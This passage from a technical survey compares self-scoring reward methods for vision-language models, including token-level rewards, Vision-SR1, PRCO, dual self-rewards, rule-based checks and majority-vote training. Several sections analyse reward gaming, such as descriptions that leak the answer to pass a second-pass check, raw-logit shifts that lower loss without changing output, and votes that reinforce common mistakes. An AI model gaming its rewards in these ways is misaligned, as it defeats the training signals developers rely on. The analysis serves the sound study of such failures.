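With 500 captions, the standard error of CHAIR_S is about 2.2 points, so the results for margins of 5 and 20 are hard to distinguish from no improvement. Nearly all the benefit appears at one of the three margins. Cui and colleagues don't report repeated runs or a separate set of images for choosing the margin. The same margin also worked for InstructBLIP, which makes pure luck less likely. But scores from a different vision encoder could have a different scale, and the developer would then need to search for a new margin.

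An ablation without the token rewards left CHAIR_S at 55.3, so PPO alone doesn't explain the gain. The reward PPO used in that run is unclear. If it was a sentence-level CLIP score, the ablation would directly compare token-level and sentence-level rewards.

Training also raised the average CLIP score of the objects that the model still invented. Cui and colleagues interpret this as better alignment. It could equally mean that training removed the invented objects CLIP could detect and left the ones CLIP mistakes for real, in which case further training with the same scorer would help less.

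### Why the three levels can't be ranked

CSR, SIMA and FiSAO all started from LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the three papers report different scores for that model before any training:

| Method | Level | Test images | CHAIR_S before → after | CHAIR_I before → after | Implied objects per caption at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSR, three rounds | sentence | 500 | 48.8 → 21.0 | 14.9 → 6.0 | 4.1 |
| SIMA | whole output | 5,000 | 50.8 → 40.9 | 11.7 → 10.4 | 5.7 |
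| FiSAO | token | 500 | 54.3 → 39.9 | 11.3 → 9.9 | 6.5 |

Random variation between samples of 500 images could explain much of the spread in CHAIR_S, but probably not the gap in CHAIR_I. FiSAO's paper reports the highest starting CHAIR_S and the lowest starting CHAIR_I, which would make sense if its captions named more objects. The prompt, the length limit and the way the model picks tokens can change how much it writes. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) shows that hallucination gets worse as descriptions grow longer.

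Newer models have the same problem. In *Revisit What You See* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a CHAIR_S of 35.2, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B has 53.6, almost the same as LLaVA-1.5-7B's 53.8. The two Qwen models have nearly equal CHAIR_I scores, 8.4 and 8.9, so the larger model's captions probably just mention more objects.

Even results within one table may not share the same base score. FiSAO's paper lists a CHAIR_S of 38.7 for the model trained on human preferences, next to a base of 54.3. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 38.7 next to a base of 48.8, the base score that Zhou and colleagues reported for CSR. At least one of the two tables therefore seems to contain a copied result. If POVID's 35.2 also belongs with the lower base, its fall is 13.6 points, slightly less than FiSAO's 14.4.

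Running the same CHAIR test on all three methods would still not isolate the effect of granularity. CSR and SIMA train with DPO, while FiSAO uses PPO, and the three differ in the amount of data and number of training rounds. SIMA's judge is also given a reference answer. A fair test would keep the scorer, prompts and optimiser the same and change only the size of the unit scored. Methods can also combine levels. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) describes CHiP, a 2025 method that uses preferences over whole responses, segments and tokens.

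### Comparing a clear image with a noisy one

Later methods drop the word list and the text encoder by measuring how much a token's score changes when the model can't see the picture properly. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, add noise to the image and compute

$$s_t = z(y_t \mid \text{clear image}) - z(y_t \mid \text{noisy image})$$

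for each token y_t, with the prompt and earlier tokens unchanged. Here z is the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. A word such as "cat" should lose support when noise obscures the cat, whereas "the" should be less affected.

Their method, TPO, then turns s_t into a weight c_t, which is 0.5 + σ(s_t) in the preferred answer and 1.5 − σ(s_t) in the rejected one. σ is the logistic function, so c_t is 1 when noise makes no difference. For each token, TPO takes the log of the current model's weight divided by the reference model's weight. It then adds the sum over all tokens to the h(y) term in the DPO loss. If s_t is 1.8 under the reference model and 5.7 under the current model, a token in the preferred answer adds 0.10 and one in the rejected answer adds −0.24. Both changes widen the gap between the answers, so the term rewards greater dependence on the image in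 both.

A token can depend on the image and still be wrong. If the model mistakes a vase for a cup, adding noise to the image could lower the logit for "cup" just as it would if the cup were real. Gu and colleagues give a similar example, in which an answer mentions a USB device that isn't there even though the model's attention to the image is high. TPO uses 5,000 preference pairs based on human corrections to determine which answer is better. The self-computed score only changes how the model learns from each token.

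| Test | Model | Untrained | DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER accuracy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.7 | 77.5 | 79.3 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 71.3 | 83.2 | 83.9 |
| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 86.5 | 86.5 | 86.4 |
| MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination, % | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5 | 58.3 | 51.0 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 45.8 |
| | Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.0 | 28.1 | 18.8 |

TPO and DPO used the same pairs, so comparing them shows what the token scores add. TPO added little on AMBER's yes-or-no questions but clearly reduced hallucinations on MMHal-Bench, where the number of faulty answers from Qwen2-VL fell from 27 to 18 out of 96. Gu and colleagues also tested the published CSR model, which scored 73.2 on AMBER. Plain DPO beat it by 4.3 points, so most of TPO's 6.1-point lead over CSR came from its human preference data rather than the token scores.

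The control experiments had mixed results. Reversing the weights, so that training discouraged dependence on the image, raised the MMHal-Bench figure to 64.6%, worse than no training. This suggests that the direction of the score matters. Another control set the noise to zero, so the two images differed only by small losses from converting the file back and forth. Accuracy on HallusionBench's hard questions, which use edited images, was still 45.3%, which preserves most of the gain from DPO (37.2%) to full TPO (48.4%). On MMHal-Bench, the zero-noise version was no better than DPO.

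Another weakness is that the score uses raw logits. Adding the same amount to every logit on the clear image raises s_t for every token but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a model could improve this part of its loss without changing what it writes. In reference answers, training raised the average score of nouns and adjectives from 1.83 to 5.72 and that of other words from 0.90 to 4.87. These increases are almost equal, which is what such a shift would produce. However, Gu and colleagues also find that attention to the image rose from 0.14 to 0.17.

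### Sharing out credit when the answer is known

By 2025 and 2026, much of the work on token scores had moved to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. A fixed test checks whether the whole response is right, and a signal from the model itself sets how strongly each token should change. These signals are self-critic rewards only in a limited sense, because the model doesn't judge its own correctness.

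*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that only a small share of tokens depends strongly on the image. Its method, VPPO, updates only the most dependent tokens and adjusts each response's advantage according to its average dependence. *Anchoring What Matters* (2026) adjusts each token's advantage according to how much perturbing the image lowers its probability, and adds a term for tokens that affect later visual reasoning. For prompts with several images, *ASTERISM* compares each token's likelihood given all the images with its likelihood given the best single image.

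The type of perturbation affects which words stand out. In examples from *Evidence-Aligned Multimodal On-Policy Self-Distillation for Fine-Grained Visual Understanding* (2026), hiding the relevant part of the image picked out the words that depended on it, while cropping the image often picked out unrelated words as well. The examples were selected, so they don't show how often that happens.

All these methods face a problem when a response is wrong for a reason unrelated to vision. Suppose a model reads two values correctly from a chart but adds them incorrectly. The response gets a negative advantage, and extra weight on visual tokens would punish the accurate readings most. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by redistributing only positive credit. In a response with a negative advantage, every token gets the same penalty.

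*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a separately trained model, Perceval, to mark hallucinated phrases. It multiplies a marked token's advantage by 1 − α in a good response and 1 + α in a bad one. With α at 0.5, a hallucinated word in a good response would still get half the positive credit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also use a separately trained model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but only while the main model is answering. It adjusts the probability of each next token without changing the main model's weights. This lowered CHAIR_S from 37.1 to 10.5 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the method is neither a self-critic nor a training reward for the main model.

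In *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether a stronger link to the image should earn more credit. They sampled eight responses per question from Qwen3.5-9B and ranked them by how closely the model's internal states matched its representation of the image. The responses with the closest match were not the most accurate.

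The OVC method first measures how much closer each token's internal state is to the image than to the text of the prompt. It then compares the average of this measure in responses with positive advantages to the average in responses with negative advantages. If the averages are the same, the measure has no direct effect on credit. If the average is higher in responses with negative advantages, the effect reverses. In the chart example, accurate readings that appear equally often in right and wrong solutions would therefore not receive an extra penalty.

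OVC raised the average score across six benchmarks by 2.0 points on Qwen3-VL-4B, 2.4 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 1.9 on Qwen3.5-9B compared with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that gives every token in a response the same advantage. It beat DelTA, which weights tokens without a visual measure, by only about one point on each of the two Qwen3-VL models. Roughly half of the gain over GSPO on those two models may therefore come from better credit assignment in general rather than from the visual measure.

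## Scoring an output by whether a second pass can use it

A model can test its own description of a picture using a question whose answer is known. It writes the description, then tries to answer the question from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description probably contained the information the question required. The score depends on the result of this second task, not on the model's opinion of what it wrote. Models that can both read and produce images can run a similar test without a known answer, by checking how well the original image or prompt can be recovered from the output.

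### Answering without the picture

Vision-SR1 applies the first kind of test. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition*, have the model respond to an image and a question in three parts: a description of the image, a chain of reasoning and a final answer. The program then gives the same model only the question and the description, and the model answers again. The total reward is

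$$r = r_{\text{visual}} + r_{\text{ans}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{fmt}}$$

Here r_ans is 1 if the first answer matches the known answer, and r_visual is 1 if the second answer does. The last term, r_fmt, rewards following the required layout and has a weight α between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues present the method as free of external visual supervision, which is accurate in that nobody labels or grades the descriptions. But both main rewards depend on an answer key. The self-critic lets the method score a description by whether it leads to the correct answer.

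Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 examples that Qwen2.5-VL-7B generated, filtered to keep only correct answers. GRPO then makes one pass over about 47,000 questions from 24 existing datasets. General visual questions, such as those about charts, make up 40% of the set, and the rest are split about equally between maths and science. The base models are the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL and MiMo-VL-7B, all from 2025.

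The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, without division by the standard deviation. Suppose, ignoring format, that one of four responses earns both rewards, two earn one each and the last earns neither. Their advantages are 1, 0, 0 and −1. The two middle responses get the same advantage even if one had a poor description and the other a wrong answer.

The ICLR 2026 version of *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition and Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* computes advantages and log-probabilities separately for the two rewards before combining them. Centring the two rewards separately and adding the results gives the same total as centring their sum, so the separation matters only if the two advantages are applied to different log-probabilities, such as those of the description and of the reasoning that follows it.

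### What a passing description can contain

Two kinds of bad description can pass this test. The examples below use an imaginary chart with three bars and the photo of the cat on a chair next to a table with only a bowl on it.

| Question | Description | Second answer | r_visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the cat sleeping on? | A cat sleeps on a chair. A bowl stands on the table. | a chair | 1 |
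| What is the cat sleeping on? | A cat sleeps on a chair. A bowl and a cup stand on the table. | a chair | 1 |
| How many things are on the table? | A cat sleeps on a chair. A bowl and a cup stand on the table. | two | 0 |
| What do the three bars add up to? | The bars show 14, 9 and 12. | 35 | 1 |
| What do the three bars add up to? | There are three bars, and their total is 35. | 35 | 1 |

The invented cup doesn't lower the reward when the question is about the cat, and training can even reinforce it. If three of four descriptions pass and one of those three mentions the cup, that description has an advantage of 0.25 from this reward, and every word in it becomes more probable, including "cup". The same error makes the description fail when the question is about the table. The reward checks only the part of a description that the question covers, so checking a whole description would take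 many different questions about each picture.

The last description in the table is an example of answer leakage. It gives the result without the evidence, so the second pass only has to copy it. For such a description, r_visual duplicates the answer reward and adds no information about perception.

A model gains most from leaking the answer into its description when the picture is hard to put into words. Suppose a model gets a geometry problem right 70% of the time when it looks at the diagram, but only 50% of the time when it works from its own description without the answer, because the description loses some of the layout. If it solves the problem first and includes its answer in the description, the description passes 70% of the time, so training favours leaking.

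Li and colleagues don't describe any check for leaked answers. In their prompt, they ask for a description "detailed enough that can lead to the correct answer" but don't forbid stating the answer. They also used the second-pass test to filter part of the fine-tuning data, and a description that contains the answer would pass that filter too.

A single second pass is also a noisy test. On a question with four options, the model can guess correctly a quarter of the time from an empty description, and more often if the question's wording hints at the answer. A good description can fail because the model then makes a reasoning mistake.

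### How much the description reward adds

Li and colleagues compare Vision-SR1 with Vision-R1, an earlier method that rewards only the answer and its format, which they retrained on their own data. They also trained a control that writes descriptions but gets no reward for them. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Base model | Untrained | Vision-R1 | Descriptions without reward | Vision-SR1 |
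|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | not reported | 49.5 |

Vision-SR1 improves the 7B Qwen model by 10.7 points, but less than two of those points come from its reward for descriptions, judging by a control trained without it. Most of that smaller gain comes from VisNumBench, a test of visual number sense, where the control scored 35.7 and Vision-SR1 scored 43.5. Vision-R1 scored 43.0 there without any reward for descriptions, so the control's score may be unusually low. On the other six benchmarks, Vision-SR1 beats the control by an average of 0.8 points. The control also lacks Vision-SR1's separate treatment of the two rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward for descriptions.

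An earlier version of the paper, which reports scores after supervised fine-tuning alone, shows that most of the improvement came from that step. On average across eight benchmarks, fine-tuning raised the 3B model's score from 40.8 to 50.8, and reinforcement learning with the self-reward raised it to 52.9. The 7B model's score rose from 45.8 to 55.1 with fine-tuning, then to 58.8 with reinforcement learning.

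Some of the gain from fine-tuning may be making up for a poor baseline. On MMMU, a test of academic subjects, Li and colleagues report scores of 33.5 for the untrained 7B model and 52.2 for Vision-SR1. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report 58.6 for the same untrained model in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*. The test settings may differ, but the 25-point gap suggests that the untrained model often failed to answer in the expected format in Li and colleagues' test.

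The paper mainly claims that the self-reward makes models use the image instead of inferring the answer from the question alone. ViLP tests this fairly directly, with questions whose likely answer from text alone is wrong for some of the images. On ViLP, Vision-SR1 beat Vision-R1 by 1.3 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.1 with MiMo-VL-7B. The gains were larger on OmniSpatial, a test of spatial reasoning, at 13.1 points with Qwen (44.2 versus 31.1) but only 2.3 with MiMo-VL.

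Li and colleagues also propose the language shortcut rate, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly even though another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can't get the right answer from the first model's description. The published rates for the seven benchmarks average 8.4% for the 3B model with the self-reward and 9.1% without it. For the 7B model, they average 8.7% in both cases. The paper prints averages of 9.8% and 10.1% for the 7B model, which suggest a small improvement but don't match the paper's rates for the individual benchmarks.

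The rate is a doubtful measure of shortcuts. The model can still see the picture when it answers, so a correct answer after an incomplete description may come from looking at the picture rather than guessing. A description that leaks the answer would count as complete and lower the rate. An invented object unrelated to the question would not affect the rate, and none of the benchmarks counts invented objects in the descriptions.

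The self-reward may also benefit text-only reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems without pictures, the 7B model fell from 73.4 to 68.2 with Vision-R1 but only to 70.8 with Vision-SR1. On the easier GSM8K, it scored 86.0 before training, 85.5 with Vision-R1 and 87.6 with Vision-SR1. Rewarding descriptions that support reasoning from text could explain these results, although the fine-tuning data also included text-only examples.

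### A leakage check, and tests on a newer model

Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, develop the idea into a method called PRCO and address leakage directly. One model alternates between two roles. As the Observer, it sees the image and the question and writes a description of the relevant evidence. As the Solver, it answers the question with the help of that description. The reward for a description c is

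$$r(c) = (1 - \text{leak}) \times \text{share of the Solver's answers that are correct}$$

A separate model, Qwen3-VL-8B, reads the question and the description. If the description gives away the answer, the model sets "leak" to 1, which cancels the reward. The chart description that gives only the total would therefore earn nothing, while the one that lists 14, 9 and 12 would keep its reward. The Observer's prompt also forbids final answers and calculations.

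The line between evidence and answer is harder to draw for simple questions. If the question is about the colour of a red bus, any useful description has to include "red", which is both the evidence and the answer. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can add noise. The checker also makes PRCO less of a self-critic, because an outside model can cancel the reward, and the Solver's score already requires an answer key.

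For each question, the model writes four descriptions and then eight answers based on each description. Averaging eight answers makes the test much less noisy than Vision-SR1's single second pass. For a description that leads to the right answer 80% of the time, the standard deviation of the score falls from 0.40 to 0.14.

PRCO trains the two roles on separate comparisons, first among the four descriptions and then among the eight answers based on one of them. A wrong calculation by the Solver therefore doesn't directly penalise the description more than the other answers based on it justify.

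The Solver works without the image for the first 40 of 200 training steps, then receives it for the rest. Once it has the image, the Solver can answer correctly despite a poor description, so a high reward no longer shows that the description was sufficient. Miao and colleagues found that without the initial image-free phase, differences between the rewards for descriptions shrank quickly, which left the Observer with little to learn from.

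The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B on 39,000 questions with known answers, and also tested the published Vision-SR1 models. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO that, like GRPO here, uses only the final answer and its format. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks of maths, logic and general visual reasoning:

| Base model | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | Vision-SR1 | PRCO |
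|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.88 | 37.97 | 41.23 | 38.81 | 42.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.45 | 45.46 | 47.41 | 44.93 | 49.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.41 | 59.75 | 61.79 | not tested | 63.05 |

In this retest, Vision-SR1 improved the 7B model by 2.5 points, far less than in its own paper, and scored slightly below plain GRPO. Its training data was different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, and Miao and colleagues were promoting a rival method. But the result is consistent with the small effect in Li and colleagues' ablation.

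PRCO uses several of DAPO's techniques, so DAPO is the right baseline. PRCO beats it by 1.3 points on the 3B model, 2.2 on the 7B and 1.3 on Qwen3-VL-8B, so the benefit is modest but persists on a stronger model. Some of the lead may come from extra computation, because PRCO generates 32 answers and four descriptions per question in training and writes a description before answering at test time.

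Removing one component at a time from PRCO on the 7B model gave these results:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full PRCO | 49.63 |
| No leakage checker | 48.68 |
| Frozen model answers from the descriptions when scoring them | 48.22 |
| No training on the descriptions | 48.19 |
| Solver never sees the image | 47.74 |
| Solver sees the image from the start | 47.16 |

Removing the leakage checker lowered the average score across eight benchmarks by about one point. The maths benchmark WeMath accounted for 80% of the total loss, with its score falling from 50.29 to 44.19. Scores on the other seven fell by 0.2 points on average, though two improved. Without repeated runs, these results only suggest that leakage did harm. Miao and colleagues don't report how often descriptions leaked an answer with or without the checker.

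Replacing the current Solver with a fixed Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered the average by 1.4 points. This is the closest test of whether the score has to come from the model in training. Miao and colleagues infer that feedback works better when the Solver improves along with the Observer. But the fixed model was also a weaker reasoner than the trained one, and they didn't try a stronger fixed model.

They also compared the rewards with quality ratings from GPT-5.5, which scored four descriptions for each of 200 training questions from 1 (erroneous or irrelevant) to 4 (accurate and comprehensive). Among descriptions for the same question, the ratings and rewards had a correlation of 0.51 and ranked 73.5% of pairs in the same order. If GPT-5.5's ratings are reliable, the reward is a useful but rough guide to quality.

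An error analysis provides stronger evidence for the method. GPT-5.1 sorted the 7B model's wrong answers on WeMath by cause, and perception errors fell by 39.2% with PRCO but only 7.6% with GRPO. PRCO also gained most on WeMath, so the difference may be smaller on other benchmarks. If the question is about a cat and the description includes a cup that isn't in the image, the leakage checker does nothing about it. The Observer's prompt probably helps a little, since it allows the model to leave out anything unrelated to the question.

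### Recovering the original input

A model that can both describe images and generate them can test an output by running the task backwards. Hong and colleagues call this a dual self-reward. If a description fits a photo, the model should find the photo relatively probable when given the description as a prompt. If a generated image fits its prompt, the model should find the prompt relatively probable as a description of the image. The two rewards are

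$$R_U = \frac{1}{|x_{\text{image}}|} \log \pi_\theta(x_{\text{image}} \mid y_{\text{text}}), \qquad R_G = \frac{1}{|x_{\text{text}}|} \log \pi_\theta(x_{\text{text}} \mid y_{\text{image}})$$

R_U scores a description and R_G scores a generated image. In both, x is the original input, y is the model's output and |x| is the number of tokens in the input. Images also consist of tokens here, because the model generates them piece by piece from a fixed vocabulary of visual codes. The program gets the probabilities of the original tokens from one forward pass, without generating anything, so the method needs neither an answer key nor image-caption pairs.

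A six-token prompt might ask for a red cup on a table. Given an image with a red cup, the model might assign each token of the prompt a probability of 0.5, so R_G is log 0.5, or −0.69. For an image with a blue cup, the probability of "red" might drop to 0.05 while the others stay the same. R_G then falls to −1.08, so the image with the red cup gets the higher reward.

This differs from the likelihood score in CSR, which favours text that the model was likely to write. If the model's probabilities in the two directions were consistent with each other, Bayes' rule would give

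$$\log \pi(x \mid y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y) + \log \pi(x)$$

The last term is the same for every description of one image, so the reward compares how probable a description is with the picture and without it. Suppose a caption with an invented cup has a probability of 0.020 with the picture and 0.010 without it, because cups often stand next to bowls, while an accurate caption has probabilities of 0.015 and 0.003. A likelihood score ranks the first caption higher, but the dual reward ranks the second higher because the picture raises its probability fivefold, compared with twofold for the first. Real models may not be consistent in this way, so the correction for language habits is only approximate.

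Descriptions are harder to score than images. Most of an image's tokens depend on textures and positions that no caption mentions. If a photo has 500 tokens and a cup covers ten of them, mentioning the cup might raise the log-probability of each of those ten by 1, which raises R_U by only 0.02. Differences in wording that slightly change the log-probabilities of all 500 tokens could easily outweigh that.

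Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-7B, a 2025 model that both reads and generates images, on 5,600 text prompts and 5,600 unrelated images. They sampled eight outputs for each input and used the highest- and lowest-reward outputs as a preference pair. They trained on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and averages log-probabilities over an answer's length.

| Direction | Test | Before | After |
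|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | T2I-CompBench: colour | 0.643 | 0.782 |
| | T2I-CompBench: shape | 0.349 | 0.579 |
| | T2I-CompBench: texture | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| | T2I-CompBench: spatial relations | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| | GenEval: overall | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| | GenEval: counting | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Image to text | LLaVA-Bench | 74.0 | 81.5 |
| | HallusionBench | 37.0 | 38.9 |
| | POPE | 86.8 | 86.6 |
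| | MMMU | 41.1 | 41.1 |

Image generation improved most. The training prompts came from T2I-CompBench's training set, so the gain on GenEval, which uses different prompts, is better evidence of general improvement. In image understanding, only the score on the small LLaVA-Bench rose clearly. The score on POPE, which tests whether the model can tell if an object is in a picture, did not improve, so there is little sign that the model recognises objects better.

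Training in one direction can harm performance in the other. When Hong and colleagues used only the reward for descriptions, the LLaVA-Bench score rose to 81.4, but the colour score for generated images fell from 0.643 to 0.531. They call this a slight degradation, though the drop is more than half as large as the gain from training on images. It also matters for the reward, because the model's image generation is used to score its descriptions. Training in both directions avoided the drop.

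Two separate models did better than one. One generated images and the other described them, and they took turns training, each on rewards from a frozen copy of the other. Hong and colleagues attribute the improvement to better rewards from specialised models, but using two models also meant that neither had to learn both tasks with the same weights.

The dual reward could have its own form of leakage, because a model could write the words of the prompt inside the image, making the prompt easy to recover even if the model had not drawn the scene. Hong and colleagues describe no check for this. The model probably did not rely on this trick, since its counting score rose on GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects are in the image.

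## Self-scoring compared with rule-based checks

Vision-SR1 combines a second pass by the model with an answer key, which is used to check whether each answer is right. Checking against a key is a rule-based check, meaning a fixed test that a program can apply without judgement. When such a test covers the whole task, there is little reason to have the model score itself.

### Four rules at work

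For an answer match, the program extracts the final answer from the response, often from a box that the prompt requires, and compares it with the known answer. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If a chart's three bars show 14, 9 and 12 and the question asks for their total, a response ending in 35 scores 1 and one ending in 40 scores 0.

When the task is to locate an object, the program compares the model's box with a labelled one. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

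$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area covered by both boxes}}{\text{area covered by at least one box}}$$

Suppose the bowl in the cat photo fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels. The model draws a box the same size, but 20 pixels too far right and 20 too far down. The boxes share 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,400 = 13,600, so the IoU is 0.47. An error of 10 pixels in each direction would give 0.68. Deng and colleagues describe two uses of this number. A program can accept only boxes above a threshold, such as 0.5, in which case the first box fails and the second passes. It can also use the IoU itself as the reward, which gives the first box more credit than a complete miss.

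A format test checks only the layout, such as whether the final answer is in the required place. The response ending in 40 passes if it puts the 40 there. *Sailing AI by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) gives the text model DeepSeek-R1 as an example of training with both accuracy and format rules. The format rule makes the program more likely to find an answer to match.

A majority vote needs no answer key. The model answers the same question several times, the program treats the most frequent answer as correct, and every response that gives that answer gets a reward of 1.

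### What rules catch and what they miss

Rule-based checks take very little compute, and a developer can see exactly why an output lost its reward. Confident wording doesn't raise a wrong answer's score. A check against ground truth stays equally reliable as the model changes. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) consider this its main advantage for long training runs.

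Open descriptions are harder to check with rules because a picture has no single correct caption. Even short answers can have several valid forms, such as "sofa" and "couch" or 0.5 and 1/2. A program can convert numbers and look up synonyms, but its developer has to foresee the variations.

An answer match also ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the full reward. If the model reads the bars as 15, 8 and 12, its total is still 35, so that response also gets the full reward, and training makes both misreadings more probable.

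Deng and colleagues compare five ways to verify generated data:

| Method | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Labels assigned in advance | no extra effort after data collection | can't handle complex cases |
| Rules | highly explainable | not robust enough for new kinds of sample |
| Self-evaluation | needs no external tools | can suffer from the model's bias or hallucinations |
| External verifiers | very robust if well defined | some cost much more |
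| Feedback from an environment | robust, with little extra effort | hard to set up in many cases |

These entries are judgements from the survey, not measurements. The table doesn't show how often each method is wrong when scoring the same outputs. Real methods also combine approaches from different rows, as SIMA does when it gives the self-judge a reference answer.

Self-scoring is useful mainly because it applies to more outputs than rule-based checks do. A model can judge a caption without an answer key, and it can score a single sentence or word of that caption. However, self-scoring requires extra model calls, and the score can change during training and share the generator's errors. Some self-scores, like rule-based checks, also don't extend to open-ended text. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) describes votes and measures of the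 model's own uncertainty as poorly suited to open-ended instructions, and instead uses the likelihood of a response under a separate model.

### How a vote rewards a common mistake

Deng and colleagues classify majority vote as a rule, while He and colleagues classify it as an intrinsic reward, meaning one that comes from the model alone. Both descriptions fit, because the model supplies the answers and a program counts them by a fixed procedure.

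Suppose the model answers the chart question 16 times. In ten responses it misreads the first bar as 19 and gives a total of 40. Four responses correctly give 35, and the other two give 38 and 33. GRPO then assigns these advantages:

| Answer | Responses | Advantage with the answer key | Advantage with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (wrong) | 10 | −0.58 | 0.77 |
| 35 (correct) | 4 | 1.73 | −1.29 |
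| 38 and 33 (wrong) | 1 each | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The vote reverses the signal for the correct answer and treats it exactly like the two stray errors.

Repeated updates compound the mistake. He and colleagues calculate where one update would lead if training carried it through to its optimum. With p as the probability of the majority answer and β as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous model, the new probability is

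$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With β = 1, the probability of the wrong total, 40, would rise from 62.5% to 82%, then 92%, then 97%. A real training step covers only part of that distance. The probability provably converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches a similar result. Neither result depends on whether that answer is correct.

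The same mechanism helps when the model is usually right. *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers. If it answers ten times independently, the correct answer wins a majority with a probability of 0.85. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the wrong answer wins a majority with the same probability. With more possible answers, the correct one can win with fewer than half the votes if the errors are spread across the other answers.

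### Votes against an answer key in visual mathematics

MM-UPT, a method from Wei and colleagues, applies GRPO with a majority vote to multimodal models. They used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three sets of visual maths questions with the answers hidden. They also trained the model on the same sets with the answers visible, and with several other methods. The scores below are averages over four visual maths benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 49.47. The last column averages the gains over the three training sets.

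| Source of the reward or selection | Training method | Geometry3K | GeoQA | MMR1 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | GRPO | 53.22 | 51.65 | 53.17 | 3.21 |
| Majority vote (MM-UPT) | GRPO | 51.23 | 51.97 | 53.17 | 2.65 |
| Model's own judgement | DPO | 51.18 | 50.27 | 50.52 | 1.19 |
| Answer key | supervised fine-tuning | 50.63 | 50.73 | 49.37 | 0.77 |
| Majority vote | supervised fine-tuning | 49.75 | 49.78 | 49.97 | 0.36 |

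With GRPO, votes achieved on average about five-sixths of the gain from the answer key. The one consistent difference was on the MathVerse benchmark, where the answer key raised the score by an average of 2.1 points and votes lowered it by 0.2.

Training on self-judgement produced a much smaller gain than training on votes, but self-judgement used DPO and votes used GRPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The training method clearly matters, because changing from supervised fine-tuning to GRPO quadrupled the gain when both used the answer key. That change had a larger effect than replacing the key with votes under GRPO. Self-judgement with DPO also did slightly better than supervised fine-tuning on answers that matched the key.

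Most of the other multimodal methods discussed so far combine a self-score with an answer key or compare self-scores with one another. MM-UPT is the clearest test of replacing the answer key with a self-score, but it covers only mathematics.

Majority voting can also work on questions that have no answer key. Wei and colleagues had the model write new questions from the images alone, then trained it on its majority answers to them. The model averaged 52.4 over the three sets, compared with 52.1 when it was trained on majority answers to the original questions, although some of the generated questions contained hallucinations.

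Training on votes lowered the average score from 49.47 to 44.11 when the training data was ThinkLite-11K, a set of questions that the model rarely answers correctly. Scores fell on all four benchmarks. Wei and colleagues recommend training with labels first, then refining with votes. On MM-Eureka-7B, a model already trained with rule-based rewards, votes added only 0.7 points.

### TTRV and training on a few test images

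*TTRV* (Singh, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) trains on unlabelled images from the test set, using just 20 for each dataset. It softens the vote by setting each response's reward to the share of samples that gave the same answer, so in the chart example 40 gets 0.625 and 35 gets 0.25. This raises the correct answer's advantage from −1.29 to −0.96, which is still negative, so training still discourages that answer.

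A second term rewards low entropy, meaning answers concentrated on a few options. As printed, it has no effect. Entropy is a property of the whole group, so every response gets the same amount, and GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean. Yet the experiments on InternVL2.5-4B show a large effect:

| Reward | Average change over five benchmarks | Change on AI2D (diagrams) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | −1.4 | −4.0 |
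| Frequency only | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Entropy only | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Both (TTRV) | +3.4 | +9.5 |

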